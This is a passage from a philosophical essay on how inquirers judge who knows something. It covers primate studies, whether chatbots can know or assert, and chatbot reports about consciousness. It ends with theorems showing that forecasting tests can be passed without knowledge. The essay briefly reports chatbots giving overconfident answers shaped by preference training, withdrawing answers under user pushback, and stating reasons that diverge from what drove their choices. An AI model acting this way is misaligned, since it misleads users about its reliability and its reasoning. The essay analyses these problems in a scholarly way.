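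Neither experiment tests an evaluator who does not know the answer. The chimpanzees saw where all the food went, and the monkeys saw every movement of the fruit. The chimpanzees did have to work out which cup their rival had taken food from, but they had seen everything the rival had seen, and usually more. *Actual Knowledge* cites Kaminski and colleagues for the claim that apes can represent another ape as knowing whether a box holds fruit without knowing this themselves, but the study's design does not support that claim.

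### Experiments in which the subject lacks the answer

An experiment by Krachun and colleagues (2009), which Phillips and colleagues also discuss, comes much closer to the patient's position. Chimpanzees and bonobos could see a human competitor watching food go into one of two containers, but could not see which one. The containers then switched places while both the apes and the human watched. When the human reached for one container, the apes preferred that one. They ignored the reach if the experimenters had shown them that the food was in the other container, so they were not blindly following a hand.

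In another version, the containers changed places while the human was not watching, so the human reached for the wrong one. Five-year-old children realised they should search in the other container, but the apes did not. The apes may have credited the first human with knowledge because that human had watched the hiding, or they may follow anyone's reach unless they already know it is wrong. The second explanation would make them more like the trusting children Reid described than like inquirers looking for indicator properties.

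Experiments on infants raise the same question. Behne and colleagues (2012) hid an object in one of two boxes so that infants could not tell which. When the experimenter pointed to a box, the infants searched there. They may have understood that the experimenter knew where the object was, or may just have followed the pointing.

Begus and Southgate (2012) found better evidence that infants choose their informants. Sixteen-month-olds often point at things to get information about them, and in this study, whether they did so depended on how competent the adult had earlier seemed. This is close to what Craig describes, since the infants lacked the information and responded to a sign that the adult could supply it.

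Knowing the answer can even make it harder to judge who else knows it. *When a Circle Becomes the Letter O* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five judged whether a character knew what was inside a toy. Three- and four-year-olds who knew what was inside tended to assume that the character knew too, and they judged less accurately than those who did not know. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge, and it weakened with age.

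### Objections from psychologists

Several commentators on *Knowledge before Belief* objected that people represent other minds in order to predict and explain behaviour. In *Actual Knowledge*, Phillips and colleagues reply that the same capacity can serve both this purpose and learning from others. If a teacher who set an exam believes that a student knows the answers, the teacher can predict what the student will write, while someone who doesn't know the answers can use the same belief to learn them from the student. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the argument that the capacity is for learning from others. If the capacity is useful for prediction whenever people share the same information, it could have evolved for prediction and later proved useful for learning.

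Michael Tomasello suggested that the basic capacity might only track which things others have encountered. A chimpanzee might, for example, mentally tag each piece of food that a rival has seen. But as the commentators Kampis and Csibra pointed out, an animal that does not know where the food is has nothing to tag. Phillips and colleagues use this point to argue that the capacity must be richer than tagging. Their argument therefore depends on experiments in which the subject is ignorant, and the evidence from apes in such experiments can be explained another way.

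The most important objection for an evaluator is that representing other people as knowing things will not help anyone learn unless they can also find out who knows what. Kampis and Csibra raised this objection, as did Handley-Miner and Young. Phillips and colleagues agree and cite research on how children decide whom to trust.

### Does the origin of an idea settle its meaning?

Some philosophers doubt that marking informants is the main purpose of talking about knowledge. Others have suggested that people say "she knows" to signal that nobody needs to inquire further, or to give an assurance. In an example from Mikkel Gerken, two friends are discussing the history of science, and one says that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the sun. Both friends already know that it does, so neither needs Galileo as an informant. Kusch and McKenna reply that the remark could mean that Galileo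 was a good informant for people in 1616. They also allow that talk of knowledge may have several equally basic functions.

Hilary Kornblith objects that the uses of a concept may reveal little about the thing itself. Gold has had an important social role, but chemists do not study that role to find out what gold is. He thinks knowledge is also a natural kind, which scientists study when they explain how animals meet their needs. Animals know things, he says, but they do not pick one another out as good informants.

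Kusch and McKenna answer that different sciences can each have their own natural kind of knowledge. Sociologists, for instance, may count as knowledge "whatever people take to be knowledge". Knowledge in this sense would not help the patient, because a successful impostor has it too. The patient needs someone who is right about the mole, and Craig and Kornblith agree on that point.

Kusch and McKenna also doubt Craig's claim that protoknowledge is the core of the modern idea of knowledge. They point out that *Homo sapiens* developed out of *Homo erectus*, but nobody thinks that *Homo erectus* is the core of *Homo sapiens*. Even if people first talked about knowledge in order to find informants, the word may since have acquired a meaning that no longer depends on that purpose.

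Miranda Fricker complains that philosophers can write their own preferences into stories about a state of nature. Kusch and McKenna reply that critics can check such a story, for example by comparing it with how children come to understand knowledge. Craig's story, in which protoknowledge does not exclude luck and that refinement comes later, seems to fit badly with one finding about children. Those aged four to six already seem to separate knowledge from lucky true belief. Phillips and colleagues describe a story in which Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is out, his sister takes it, considers putting it in the green cupboard, and then puts it back in the red one. Children who can clearly represent knowledge fail to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard.

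Craig could reply that these children may be losing track of what Maxi thinks once the chocolate has moved without his seeing it, rather than rejecting luck. He also says that his stages are not a history, so evidence about the order in which children learn things cannot refute him directly. But to the extent that such evidence cannot count against his story, it cannot support it either.

### Signs that impostors can copy

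In Craig's model, the villagers cooperate. Bernard Williams objected that Craig cannot take this for granted, and Kusch and McKenna agree. People who benefit from being believed have a reason to imitate whatever signs inquirers look for. An impostor tries to look like a good informant (Craig's sixth requirement) without being likely to be right (his first).

Signs of a good informant are safest to rely on when the only practical way to acquire them also gives a person the knowledge. Anyone who climbs the tree to look like a good informant about tigers can then see any that are there, but putting on a white coat does not teach anyone to read a slide.

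Imitation can do more harm than just making a sign useless. Suppose that 80 of the 100 healers in a region know their trade. All 80 wear a blue cap, and so do 2 of the other 20. A healer in a blue cap then has about a 98% chance of knowing the trade. If the remaining 18 put on caps too, the chance falls to 80%, the same as for a healer chosen at random. But if patients pay well for anyone in a blue cap, untrained people may put one on and take up healing. If 120 of them do, only 80 of the 220 healers in caps know the trade, or about 36%, and patients would have been better off if nobody had ever relied on caps.

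Recommendations can fail in the same way, since impostors can recommend one another. People who know may also lack the signs that inquirers expect. Fricker criticises both Craig and Williams for ignoring how social categories affect who counts as a good informant. If villagers take only men seriously as lookouts, they will ignore a woman at the top of the tree who has seen the tiger.

Evaluators can also take an honest sign to show more than it does. Phillips and colleagues report that children aged three to five will assume that someone who has only touched an object knows what colour it is. Touching an object is a good sign that someone knows its shape, but touch does not reveal colour. The tenant may make a similar mistake if he takes the chatbot's fluent English as a sign that it has understood the Japanese lease.

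Craig's account explains why evaluators look for signs, but not which signs are still reliable. To find out whether blue caps still indicate that a healer knows the trade, someone has to compare what healers in blue caps say with what turns out to be true. A patient who cannot check even one diagnosis will need other people to make that comparison.

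## Whether an AI system can know or testify

When evaluators assess a healer or a dermatologist, they look for signs that a person knows something. But the tenant asked a chatbot whether his landlord may keep the deposit, and a chatbot may not be the kind of thing that can know the answer or tell it to him. Craig distinguished between being told something by an informant and finding it out by observation, as people learn the time from a clock. Philosophers disagree about which of these happens when someone learns from a chatbot. Some deny that a chatbot can assert anything, while others credit it with knowledge and beliefs. Still others would rely on it as an instrument, or think that it passes on some of what human speakers have found out.

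### Speech without cooperation

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot assert anything. By assertion he means giving one's word in a way that lets the hearer gain knowledge. He builds on Paul Grice's theory that people in a conversation cooperate, each contributing what its purpose requires. According to Almotahari, a cooperative speaker has discursive respect for the hearer. This is a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. He argues as follows:

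1. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful human assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert anything.

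Step 2 may seem surprising, since a chatbot's replies usually suit what the user wants. Almotahari defends it with a moral argument. If two people work on something together and one respects the other's part in it, the other owes respect in return. Someone who takes the benefit without returning it is "mooching". So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them the same. Almotahari thinks people owe chatbots no such respect, and concludes that chatbots do not have it for their users.

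In the main reply, which Almotahari quotes, Freiman and Miller (2020) ask why, if an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion, the same announcement by a computer isn't. It has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way. If real assertion requires beliefs and intentions, a defender of this reply can call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, language models cannot quasi-assert either, and that if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from human assertion.

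The moral argument is hard to accept as support for step 2 because Almotahari uses a harder question, what people owe to chatbots, to answer an easier one, whether a chatbot takes account of the tenant's goal. His conclusion also allows the tenant to learn from the chatbot, since he grants that language models may transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do.

Almotahari also doubts whether chatbots know what words mean. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) is more open to the idea that their words have meaning. It holds that to produce the English word "racket", a speaker must have acquired it through a chain of earlier speakers. Someone who had never encountered English but scratched those letters in the sand would not have written the word, and neither would a wave that left the same marks. The paper argues that this sort of account applies to chatbots as well as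 people. A chatbot's training text does connect it with earlier users of the word. If that connection is enough, the sentence on the tenant's screen has a meaning and can be true or false, even if nobody has asserted it.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models have beliefs but still holds their output to the standards for assertions. If a chatbot with no tracking data says that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whether or not the chatbot has beliefs. DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. People often prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. As a result, users may learn little from a model's wording about how likely it is to be right. Suppose that a model gives each of 50 answers an internal probability of 70%,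 and 35 are correct. The probabilities are accurate, but if the model states all 50 answers without expressing doubt, a user who believes them all will be wrong 15 times.

### From right answers to knowledge

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that chatbots have minds much like ours. Any user can observe, they say, that ChatGPT understands and correctly answers questions like "What is the capital of France?" In their view, a system that keeps giving right answers to different questions about a subject has some knowledge of it, and whatever has knowledge also has beliefs. They also hold that answering is an action, and that actions require intentions and goals.

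Cappelen and Dever treat right answers as strong evidence of knowledge. They do not claim that knowing consists in giving right answers, and they deny that their position is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he is probably the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. Similarly, right answers can be good evidence of a mind even though philosophers can imagine a mindless system that answers questions perfectly.

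Even if functionalism were true, it would not settle whether an AI system has beliefs, because, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, the answer depends on which role a functionalist has in mind. If beliefs are dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways, AI agents built on language models can have them. But if beliefs must play the role that an empirical theory of human cognition gives them, such agents may be too different from people internally to have them.

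Cappelen and Dever's best argument is a comparison with exams. Teachers set exams because right answers show what students know. Someone who accepts that a chatbot correctly answered a question about Spain, but denies that it knew the answer, needs a reason for treating it differently from a student. They also need another explanation of why it keeps being right, or they cannot say whether to consult it again.

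Murray Shanahan gave a reason for the different treatment in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because at bottom its model only predicts how a sequence continues. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he wrote that it is natural to say, loosely, that ChatGPT "knows" you are a computer scientist, but noted that nobody can ask a simple text-based system whether a pot is full of water. He then considered systems that also take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, as many chatbots now do.

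Cappelen and Dever reply that a description can be correct without being complete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the goal a process selects for is different from the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things in the process. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to track the truth because this improves its predictions.

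These replies make it reasonable to think that a chatbot *could* know things, but they help the tenant less. Cappelen and Dever's inference begins with answers that are reliably correct, and he cannot tell whether the chatbot's answers about Japanese leases are. Cappelen and Dever also argue that mistakes do not show the absence of a mind, since children make things up and plainly have minds. That is true, but something can have a mind and still be a poor source of legal advice.

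### Four conditions for belief, applied to one answer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do not think that a model's behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. Offering people bets is one way to find out what they believe, but this does not work with a language model because it cannot collect winnings. Researchers can examine and alter a model's internal activity in detail, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a representation of truth, which would mark statements as true or false and help determine the model's output. Researchers search for such representations with probes, small classifiers that read information from this activity.

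Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose that the tenant's chatbot answers that the landlord may keep the deposit, and that researchers find something inside the model that seems to mark this statement as true. They could test it against the conditions as follows:

- *Accuracy*: The marks should mostly be right for statements that the researchers can check and expect the model to have learned, such as "Tokyo is in Japan". They cannot use the statement about the deposit, because they do not know whether it is true.
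- *Coherence*: The marks should respect logic and meaning. If "the landlord may keep the deposit" is marked true, "the landlord may not keep the deposit" should be marked false, and "the landlord need not return the deposit" should be marked true.
- *Uniformity*: The researchers should be able to read the marks in the same way across subjects. A method that works for cities and numbers but fails for leases would not help the tenant.
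- *Use*: The marks should affect what the model does. If the researchers switch this one to false and ask how much money the tenant will have after he moves out, the model should now count the deposit.

No single condition is enough. In any set of well-settled statements, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, so an accurate mark might stand for "easy to verify" instead of "true". Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. They don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but they know that a model should not mark both claims as true. Even so, coherent marks might stand for what most Westerners believe, which may be about as coherent as what is true.

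Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth the same way across different kinds of statement, matters most to evaluators because it would give them a reason to extend a method from statements they have checked to ones they have not. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that models may represent truth differently even for closely related kinds of statement, such as affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

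A mark that met all four conditions would show that the chatbot believes the landlord may keep the deposit. To count as knowledge, the belief would also have to be true and have a good basis. Cappelen and Dever doubt that researchers need to look inside the chatbot at all. They argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state, since a person may follow rules of grammar that no examination of the brain would detect. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many theories of belief do not require internal representations, but they ask for them because they want to measure what models believe, including on questions whose answers nobody has.

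### Reading a chatbot as an instrument

The tenant could set aside the question of whether chatbots have beliefs. People rely on thermometers without crediting them with knowledge. As *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) puts it, we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI systems. It leaves open whether these systems form justified beliefs, and calls for evidence of trustworthiness that others can verify, such as demonstrable competence. The paper connects this with reliabilism, the view, defended by Goldman in 1979, that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process behind it. On this view, an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding what truth is, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

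There is a good argument for the instrument view. Knowledge and sincerity together make a speaker's answer safe to accept, but Lackey's example of the creationist teacher shows that a reliable arrangement can replace both. So even if Almotahari is right that chatbots cannot assert anything, the tenant can still learn from a reliable one. US rulemakers reasoned in much the same way when they asked about validation and error rates for their proposed rule on AI evidence.

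The comparison with a thermometer is weakest in one respect: a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, while a thermometer measures one thing over a range its makers know. Suppose a chatbot is right about 98% of questions on leases in general but only 60% of questions on Japanese leases. If the tenant's lease is Japanese, the first figure would badly mislead him. He would need to know which features of his question affect the chatbot's accuracy. Physics identifies what affects a thermometer's accuracy, but nobody has a theory that does this for chatbots.

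Petruzella also observes that people do not usually treat chatbots as instruments. They argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive. People may be wrong to treat chatbots this way. DeVilling reports a 2024 exchange in which a user asked a chatbot for the time in Tokyo and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user questioned this, the chatbot apologised and said it had no access to the current time. A user who took this as a colleague's apology might trust the chatbot more afterwards, while one who thought of the chatbot as an instrument would want to know whether it also withdraws correct answers when a user objects.

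### What a chatbot inherits from human speakers

A thermometer responds to the temperature, but a chatbot's knowledge of leases, if it has any, comes largely from what people have written. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) asks how much support such writing gives the chatbot's answers. He calls an output answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. He counts any tools, records, sensors and reviewers that can affect the answer as part of the system.

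Reynolds distinguishes derivative from live answerability. Lawyers and tenants have written about leases, and others have corrected their mistakes. If the effects of those corrections survive training, the chatbot has derivative answerability. It has live answerability only if a new mismatch between its answer and the facts can affect its output now. Corrective control, Reynolds's term for the ability to detect and repair new errors, also requires that evidence of the error reach the system, that the check be independent enough to expose it, and that the revision improve the answer.

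The sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" can have very different support depending on how it was produced. If it comes from a calibrated laboratory test, people can use the test's logs and standards to find a mistake. But a text-only model might produce the same sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports, in which case nothing about the sample has influenced the figure.

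The tenant's chatbot falls somewhere between these cases. He pasted in the lease, so it can consult the wording of the clause directly. If the law on deposits changed last month, it can take the change into account only if it can look up current law. If it misreads the clause, it may repeat the misreading when asked to try again, while a person who reads Japanese could notice the error. Errors in computer programs are easier to catch, because a model can run the code it has written and correct it when a test fails.

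Reynolds predicts from this that access to records should help most with questions for which the records were missing, and that training on people's preferences should make a chatbot more pleasant to talk to before it makes its answers more answerable. He concedes that a simpler theory, on which performance depends on what information a system has, could predict these results too. He therefore proposes the harder test of whether his scheme predicts results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does.

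A critic might say that a chatbot inherits only a way of talking. According to Reynolds, Ruyant (2026) concludes that language models represent what it would be appropriate to write, rather than the world. Reynolds does not dispute this. If Ruyant is right, a chatbot will be accurate where people generally write what is true, as they do about the capital of France, and inaccurate where they repeat a myth. The inherited support is then real but uneven, and the tenant would need to know how accurately people have written about Japanese leases.

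### Where the choice of view matters

The four views recommend different kinds of evidence:

| View | What an evaluator should look for | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cannot assert anything | A person or organisation that takes responsibility for the answer | A lawyer who has read the lease and stands by the conclusion |
| Right answers are evidence of knowledge | Correct answers to varied questions on the same topic | A good record on other questions about Japanese leases |
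| Chatbots are instruments | Error rates from tests under similar conditions | Tests on leases in Japanese, with questions from people who cannot read them |
| Chatbots inherit support from human speakers | Good sources, and ways for new errors to come to light | Access to current law, and a second reader for the clause |

The tenant could collect all of this evidence without choosing a view. Suppose lawyers had checked the chatbot's answers to 200 questions just like his and found 190 correct. Cappelen and Dever could say that it knows a lot about Japanese leases, and someone who thinks of it as an instrument could say that it is 95% accurate. Either way, the tenant should be about 95% confident in its answer. None of the views gives him a reason to trust it because it writes well.

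The choice matters more when the answer turns out to be wrong. If a chatbot cannot give its word, the tenant cannot hold anyone to the answer unless a person or company has accepted responsibility for it. The choice also affects what kind of failure he should expect, because a chatbot with beliefs and goals could mislead him deliberately, while an instrument could only be inaccurate. But he should take much the same precaution either way. If a landlords' association had trained the chatbot, he should look for a second source, whether he suspected it of lying or of being badly calibrated.

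### Reports about inner states

A lawyer could eventually tell the tenant whether the chatbot was right about the deposit. But if a user asks a chatbot whether it is conscious, no outsider can check the reply against a known answer. Training makes this harder, as Petruzella explains in his account of the "credibility trap". If developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, its denials may only show that the training worked. The same is true if they train it to claim consciousness or express uncertainty.

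Petruzella argues that people treat chatbots' reports inconsistently. They evaluate what a chatbot says about history or law much as they would evaluate testimony, but when it talks about its own experience, they dismiss what it says because of the subject, without examining the particular statement. He separates four kinds of report: on uncertainty and other limitations, on preferences, on feelings such as interest, and on conscious experience. Developers take "I'm uncertain" seriously because it is useful to them, while people tend to disregard "I find this interesting," which might create moral obligations. Petruzella compares this with what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which hearers give speakers too little credit because of prejudice against a group. He asks people to evaluate the reports by the same procedures as other testimony, not to believe them.

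Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives a reason for treating them differently. She holds that a machine's statement is evidence about its inner states only if it refers to the machine that produces it and is causally connected to the state it reports. To see whether such statements meet these conditions, she traced their origins in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models whose developers have published intermediate versions.

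Her study covered 66 versions of OLMo 2 from the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, and three later stages. It also covered about 90,000 model outputs and four collections of training text. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the ordinary text but frequent in the example dialogues that developers chose for the next phase. In OLMo 2, those dialogues contained roughly 0.6 billion word-sized pieces of text, against 4 trillion in the first phase. They made first-person talk as an AI the default. Further training on preferred answers then suppressed claims to be conscious.

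The models' descriptions of themselves also depended heavily on how they were prompted. When Šekrst removed the formatting that signals a conversation with an assistant, most of the trained self-description disappeared. When she asked a trained model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. The reports did not vary with any inner state that she could identify. She concludes that neither the models' denials nor their claims are evidence about what they report.

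Children learn the words "I'm in pain" from adults, but their reports are still evidence because they tend to say this when they are in pain. So the lack of any connection with an inner state is a stronger reason to doubt a report than the origin of its wording. Šekrst's results cover only small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and she says they don't show anything about the much larger systems that people now use.

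For the models she studied, Šekrst has a good answer to Petruzella. A chatbot's statement about leases can draw support from people who knew about leases, but people who wrote about their feelings were not describing the chatbot's. Because of this difference, treating the two kinds of statement differently need not be prejudice. Petruzella's charge does hold against anyone who dismisses a chatbot's claim to be conscious but cites its denial as reassurance.

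Evaluators can partly check some of the other reports. When a model says "I'm uncertain", they can check how often its answer is wrong. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) describes an indirect way to check what models say about their reasons. Models from four families chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes such as safety and effectiveness, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used one set of choices to work out how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and then predicted its choices in new cases.

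The predictions matched the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute a model named was the one that best explained the predicted choice only about 61% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would have given about 25%, so the reports carried some information. Some mismatches may be errors in the reconstruction, which Freedman and Toni do not treat as the truth about what drove a choice.

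Evaluators have no such substitute for an answer key when they check reports of conscious experience. Cappelen and Dever would approach the question differently, since they infer mental states from what chatbots can do. They even suggest that if having desires requires feeling pleasure, this is a reason to think that chatbots can feel it. Their argument does not rely on the chatbot's testimony, which may be very weak evidence here. If training makes a model deny being conscious 99 times out of 100 whether or not it is conscious, its denial should not change how confident an evaluator is that it is conscious.

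## Whether past right answers show knowledge of an unchecked one

A chatbot's right answers to other questions about leases give a tenant reason to trust its answer about his deposit only if those questions were like his. But a track record covers only questions that somebody could check, and the tenant cannot check the answer to his. Whatever makes it hard to check may also make the chatbot more likely to get it wrong.

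### From checked questions to unchecked ones

A track record is most useful when the speaker reached the checked and the unchecked answers by the same method. This is true of Goldman's example, an eclipse predicted over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone who reads the prediction today will be there to see whether it comes true. But astronomers calculate the dates of all eclipses in much the same way, and people have watched many of their earlier predictions come true. If the method were faulty, someone would probably have noticed by now. The same record would be much weaker evidence for an astronomer's claim that there is life on a distant planet, since she cannot have worked this out from the movements of the sun and moon.

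An evaluator can infer little about unchecked answers from a record alone. Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000 questions about leases, and lawyers could check 200 of the answers and found 190 correct. The chatbot was right 19% of the time if all the unchecked answers are wrong, and 99% of the time if they are all right. To narrow this range, the evaluator has to assume something about how the unchecked questions compare with the checked ones.

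Easy questions tend to be easier to check, so a chatbot's record on checkable questions can overstate its accuracy on uncheckable ones. Suppose the chatbot gets 95% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. If 90% of the checkable questions are easy, its record will be 90.5%. If only 20% of the uncheckable questions are easy, it will be right about just 59% of them. The record could therefore give the tenant far too much confidence even if the lawyers made no mistakes in checking the answers.

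### Records that mislead

In *Track Records*, Huang describes two difficulties that philosophers usually raise. Laypeople seldom have access to what an expert used to believe, since scientists publish only a fraction of their beliefs and few laypeople look up even those. Laypeople also usually cannot judge the beliefs they do find.

Records can still mislead people who have overcome both difficulties. A top scientist who works only on extremely hard questions may have a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Experts may also share their controversial opinions more often than their settled ones, because the public finds the settled ones less interesting.

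Huang argues that track records can fail even when everyone can see them and nobody misjudges them. She simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates their estimate with some error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rate one another but form their estimates alone. In the other, they also draw on the estimates of colleagues with the best records.

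The simulated scientists who listened to their most successful colleagues ended up less accurate overall. Their community was also worse at recognising its real experts, as measured by how well a scientist's standing predicted their accuracy. Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few people. The result does not count against a patient who looks up a dermatologist's record, because the patient's choice does not change what dermatologists believe. It is a reason to be cautious about the profession's own rankings if dermatologists form their opinions by following whoever has done well so far. However, real scientists also share data and arguments, while the simulated ones shared only their conclusions.

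### Calibrated forecasts from people who know nothing

Counting right answers does not work when a speaker gives probabilities. If a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain and it rains, she was neither right nor wrong. Evaluators can instead test her calibration, which is how closely the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%.

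A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about tomorrow in particular. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be calibrated by saying 30% every day. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can tell you whether it will rain the next day.

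The Brier score separates them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. It is the sum of the calibration error and a second part, called refinement, which is low when the forecaster has sorted the days into groups and the days within each group have similar weather. The table below shows three forecasters over 100 days, 30 of them wet. All three are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in refinement.

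| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 |
| 60% on 50 days, including all the wet ones, and 0% on the other 50 | 0.12 |
| 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones | 0 |

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend testing forecasters by their Brier scores for this reason. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are. In a desert where it rains on 1 day in 100, someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day gets a nearly perfect score of about 0.01. Evaluators should therefore compare a speaker's score with what an ignorant person could have scored on the same questions. The same precaution applies to chatbots. A chatbot that is right about 70% of legal questions and states 70% confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the tenant decide which answers to believe.

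### How to pass a test without knowing anything

The forecaster who always says 30% at least needs to know how often it rains. Mathematicians have shown that a forecaster can pass many tests without knowing even that. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, begin with a simple test that compares the average forecast with the share of wet days. To pass it, a forecaster only has to look at the record so far:

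- If his forecasts have been too low on average, he says 100%.
- If they have been too high, he says 0%.
- If they have been exactly right, he says 50%.

Each forecast moves his average forecast closer to the share of wet days, or at least no further from it. The sum of his forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than 0.5. After 100 days, his average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the share of wet days, whatever the weather has been.

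The calibration test is harder to pass because the days that received each forecast are checked separately. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can fail it badly, for example if it rains whenever he gives a chance of rain below 50% and stays dry whenever he gives 50% or more. But Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), found that if he chooses his forecasts partly at random, in the right way, he will be calibrated in the long run however the weather turns out. This works because the weather cannot then depend on the forecast he is about to give.

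Hart (2022) proves that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. The ignorant forecaster can therefore guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points in 1,000 days, and at most 5 points in 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose that a test runs for n days and then passes or fails the forecaster. Suppose also that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster can pass with the same chance.

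The proof treats the test as a game. The forecaster chooses a set of forecasts, Nature chooses the weather, and the forecaster wins if he passes. Either player may choose at random.

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows how Nature is randomising, and so knows the true probability of every possible sequence of weather. He can announce those probabilities, and he will pass with a chance of at least 1 − ε.
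2. So for every random strategy that Nature could use, the forecaster has a reply that wins at least that often.
3. The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if a player can secure a certain chance of winning when he knows the other's random strategy, he can secure the same chance without knowing it, by randomising in the right way.
4. So the forecaster has a way of choosing forecasts at random that passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε against everything Nature can do, including every fixed sequence of weather.

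The simplest form of the minimax theorem requires a finite game. This game is effectively finite because there are only 2ⁿ sequences of weather over n days, and sets of forecasts that would pass on the same sequences can be treated as the same. Sandroni used a more general version of the theorem.

If a test passes experts 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can also pass it 95% of the time. Lengthening the test does not prevent this. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit, provided the verdict depends only on the weather and the forecasts so far. Shmaya proved that essentially every test of day-by-day forecasts has the same weakness.

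*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can easily cheat. An evaluator uses a fair coin as a benchmark and passes anyone who gave the actual weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the benchmark. The ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1 in 1,023. He passes unless the sequence he ruled out occurs, so his chance of passing is 99.9%. A forecaster who knew that the weather behaved like a fair coin, and said so, would fail because he would only equal the benchmark.

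### When the theorems do not apply

The theorems prove that an ignorant forecaster could pass, but they don't show that many do. They also depend on assumptions that an evaluator can sometimes avoid.

The forecaster has to know the test, or at least how likely the evaluator is to choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy is safe against all the tests he might face. A student who doesn't know what will be on the exam is in a similar position.

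An evaluator can also ask a forecaster for a complete theory at the start, including what he would predict after weather that never occurs, rather than only daily forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) uses this requirement to construct a test that is unlikely to reject the truth and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The test only works if the evaluator is willing to wait without a fixed deadline, and a dermatologist probably could not supply such a theory.

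A more practical solution is to ask questions that force the speaker to commit. Suppose the evaluator knows that the chance of rain is always either at most 10% or at least 90%, and rejects any forecast in between. The test passes forecasters who pick the right side on at least 70 of 100 days. An expert will be right on about 90 days and will almost certainly pass. If wet and dry days are equally common and follow no pattern, an ignorant forecaster will be right on about 50 days and has about 4 chances in 100,000 of reaching 70.

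Pomatto's general result explains why this works. He considers an outside observer who knows which sets of probabilities are possible but not which is true. A reliable test exists if and only if such an observer could arrive at forecasts far from every possible set. In the example, an observer who had no idea which days would be wet would forecast 50%, and the evaluator already knows that 50% is never correct.

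Yes-or-no answers require an extreme degree of commitment. A dermatologist who has to call each of 100 moles malignant or benign cannot hedge by giving a probability. The evaluator still has to include enough moles of both kinds, because if 99 are benign, anyone can score 99% by always saying "benign".

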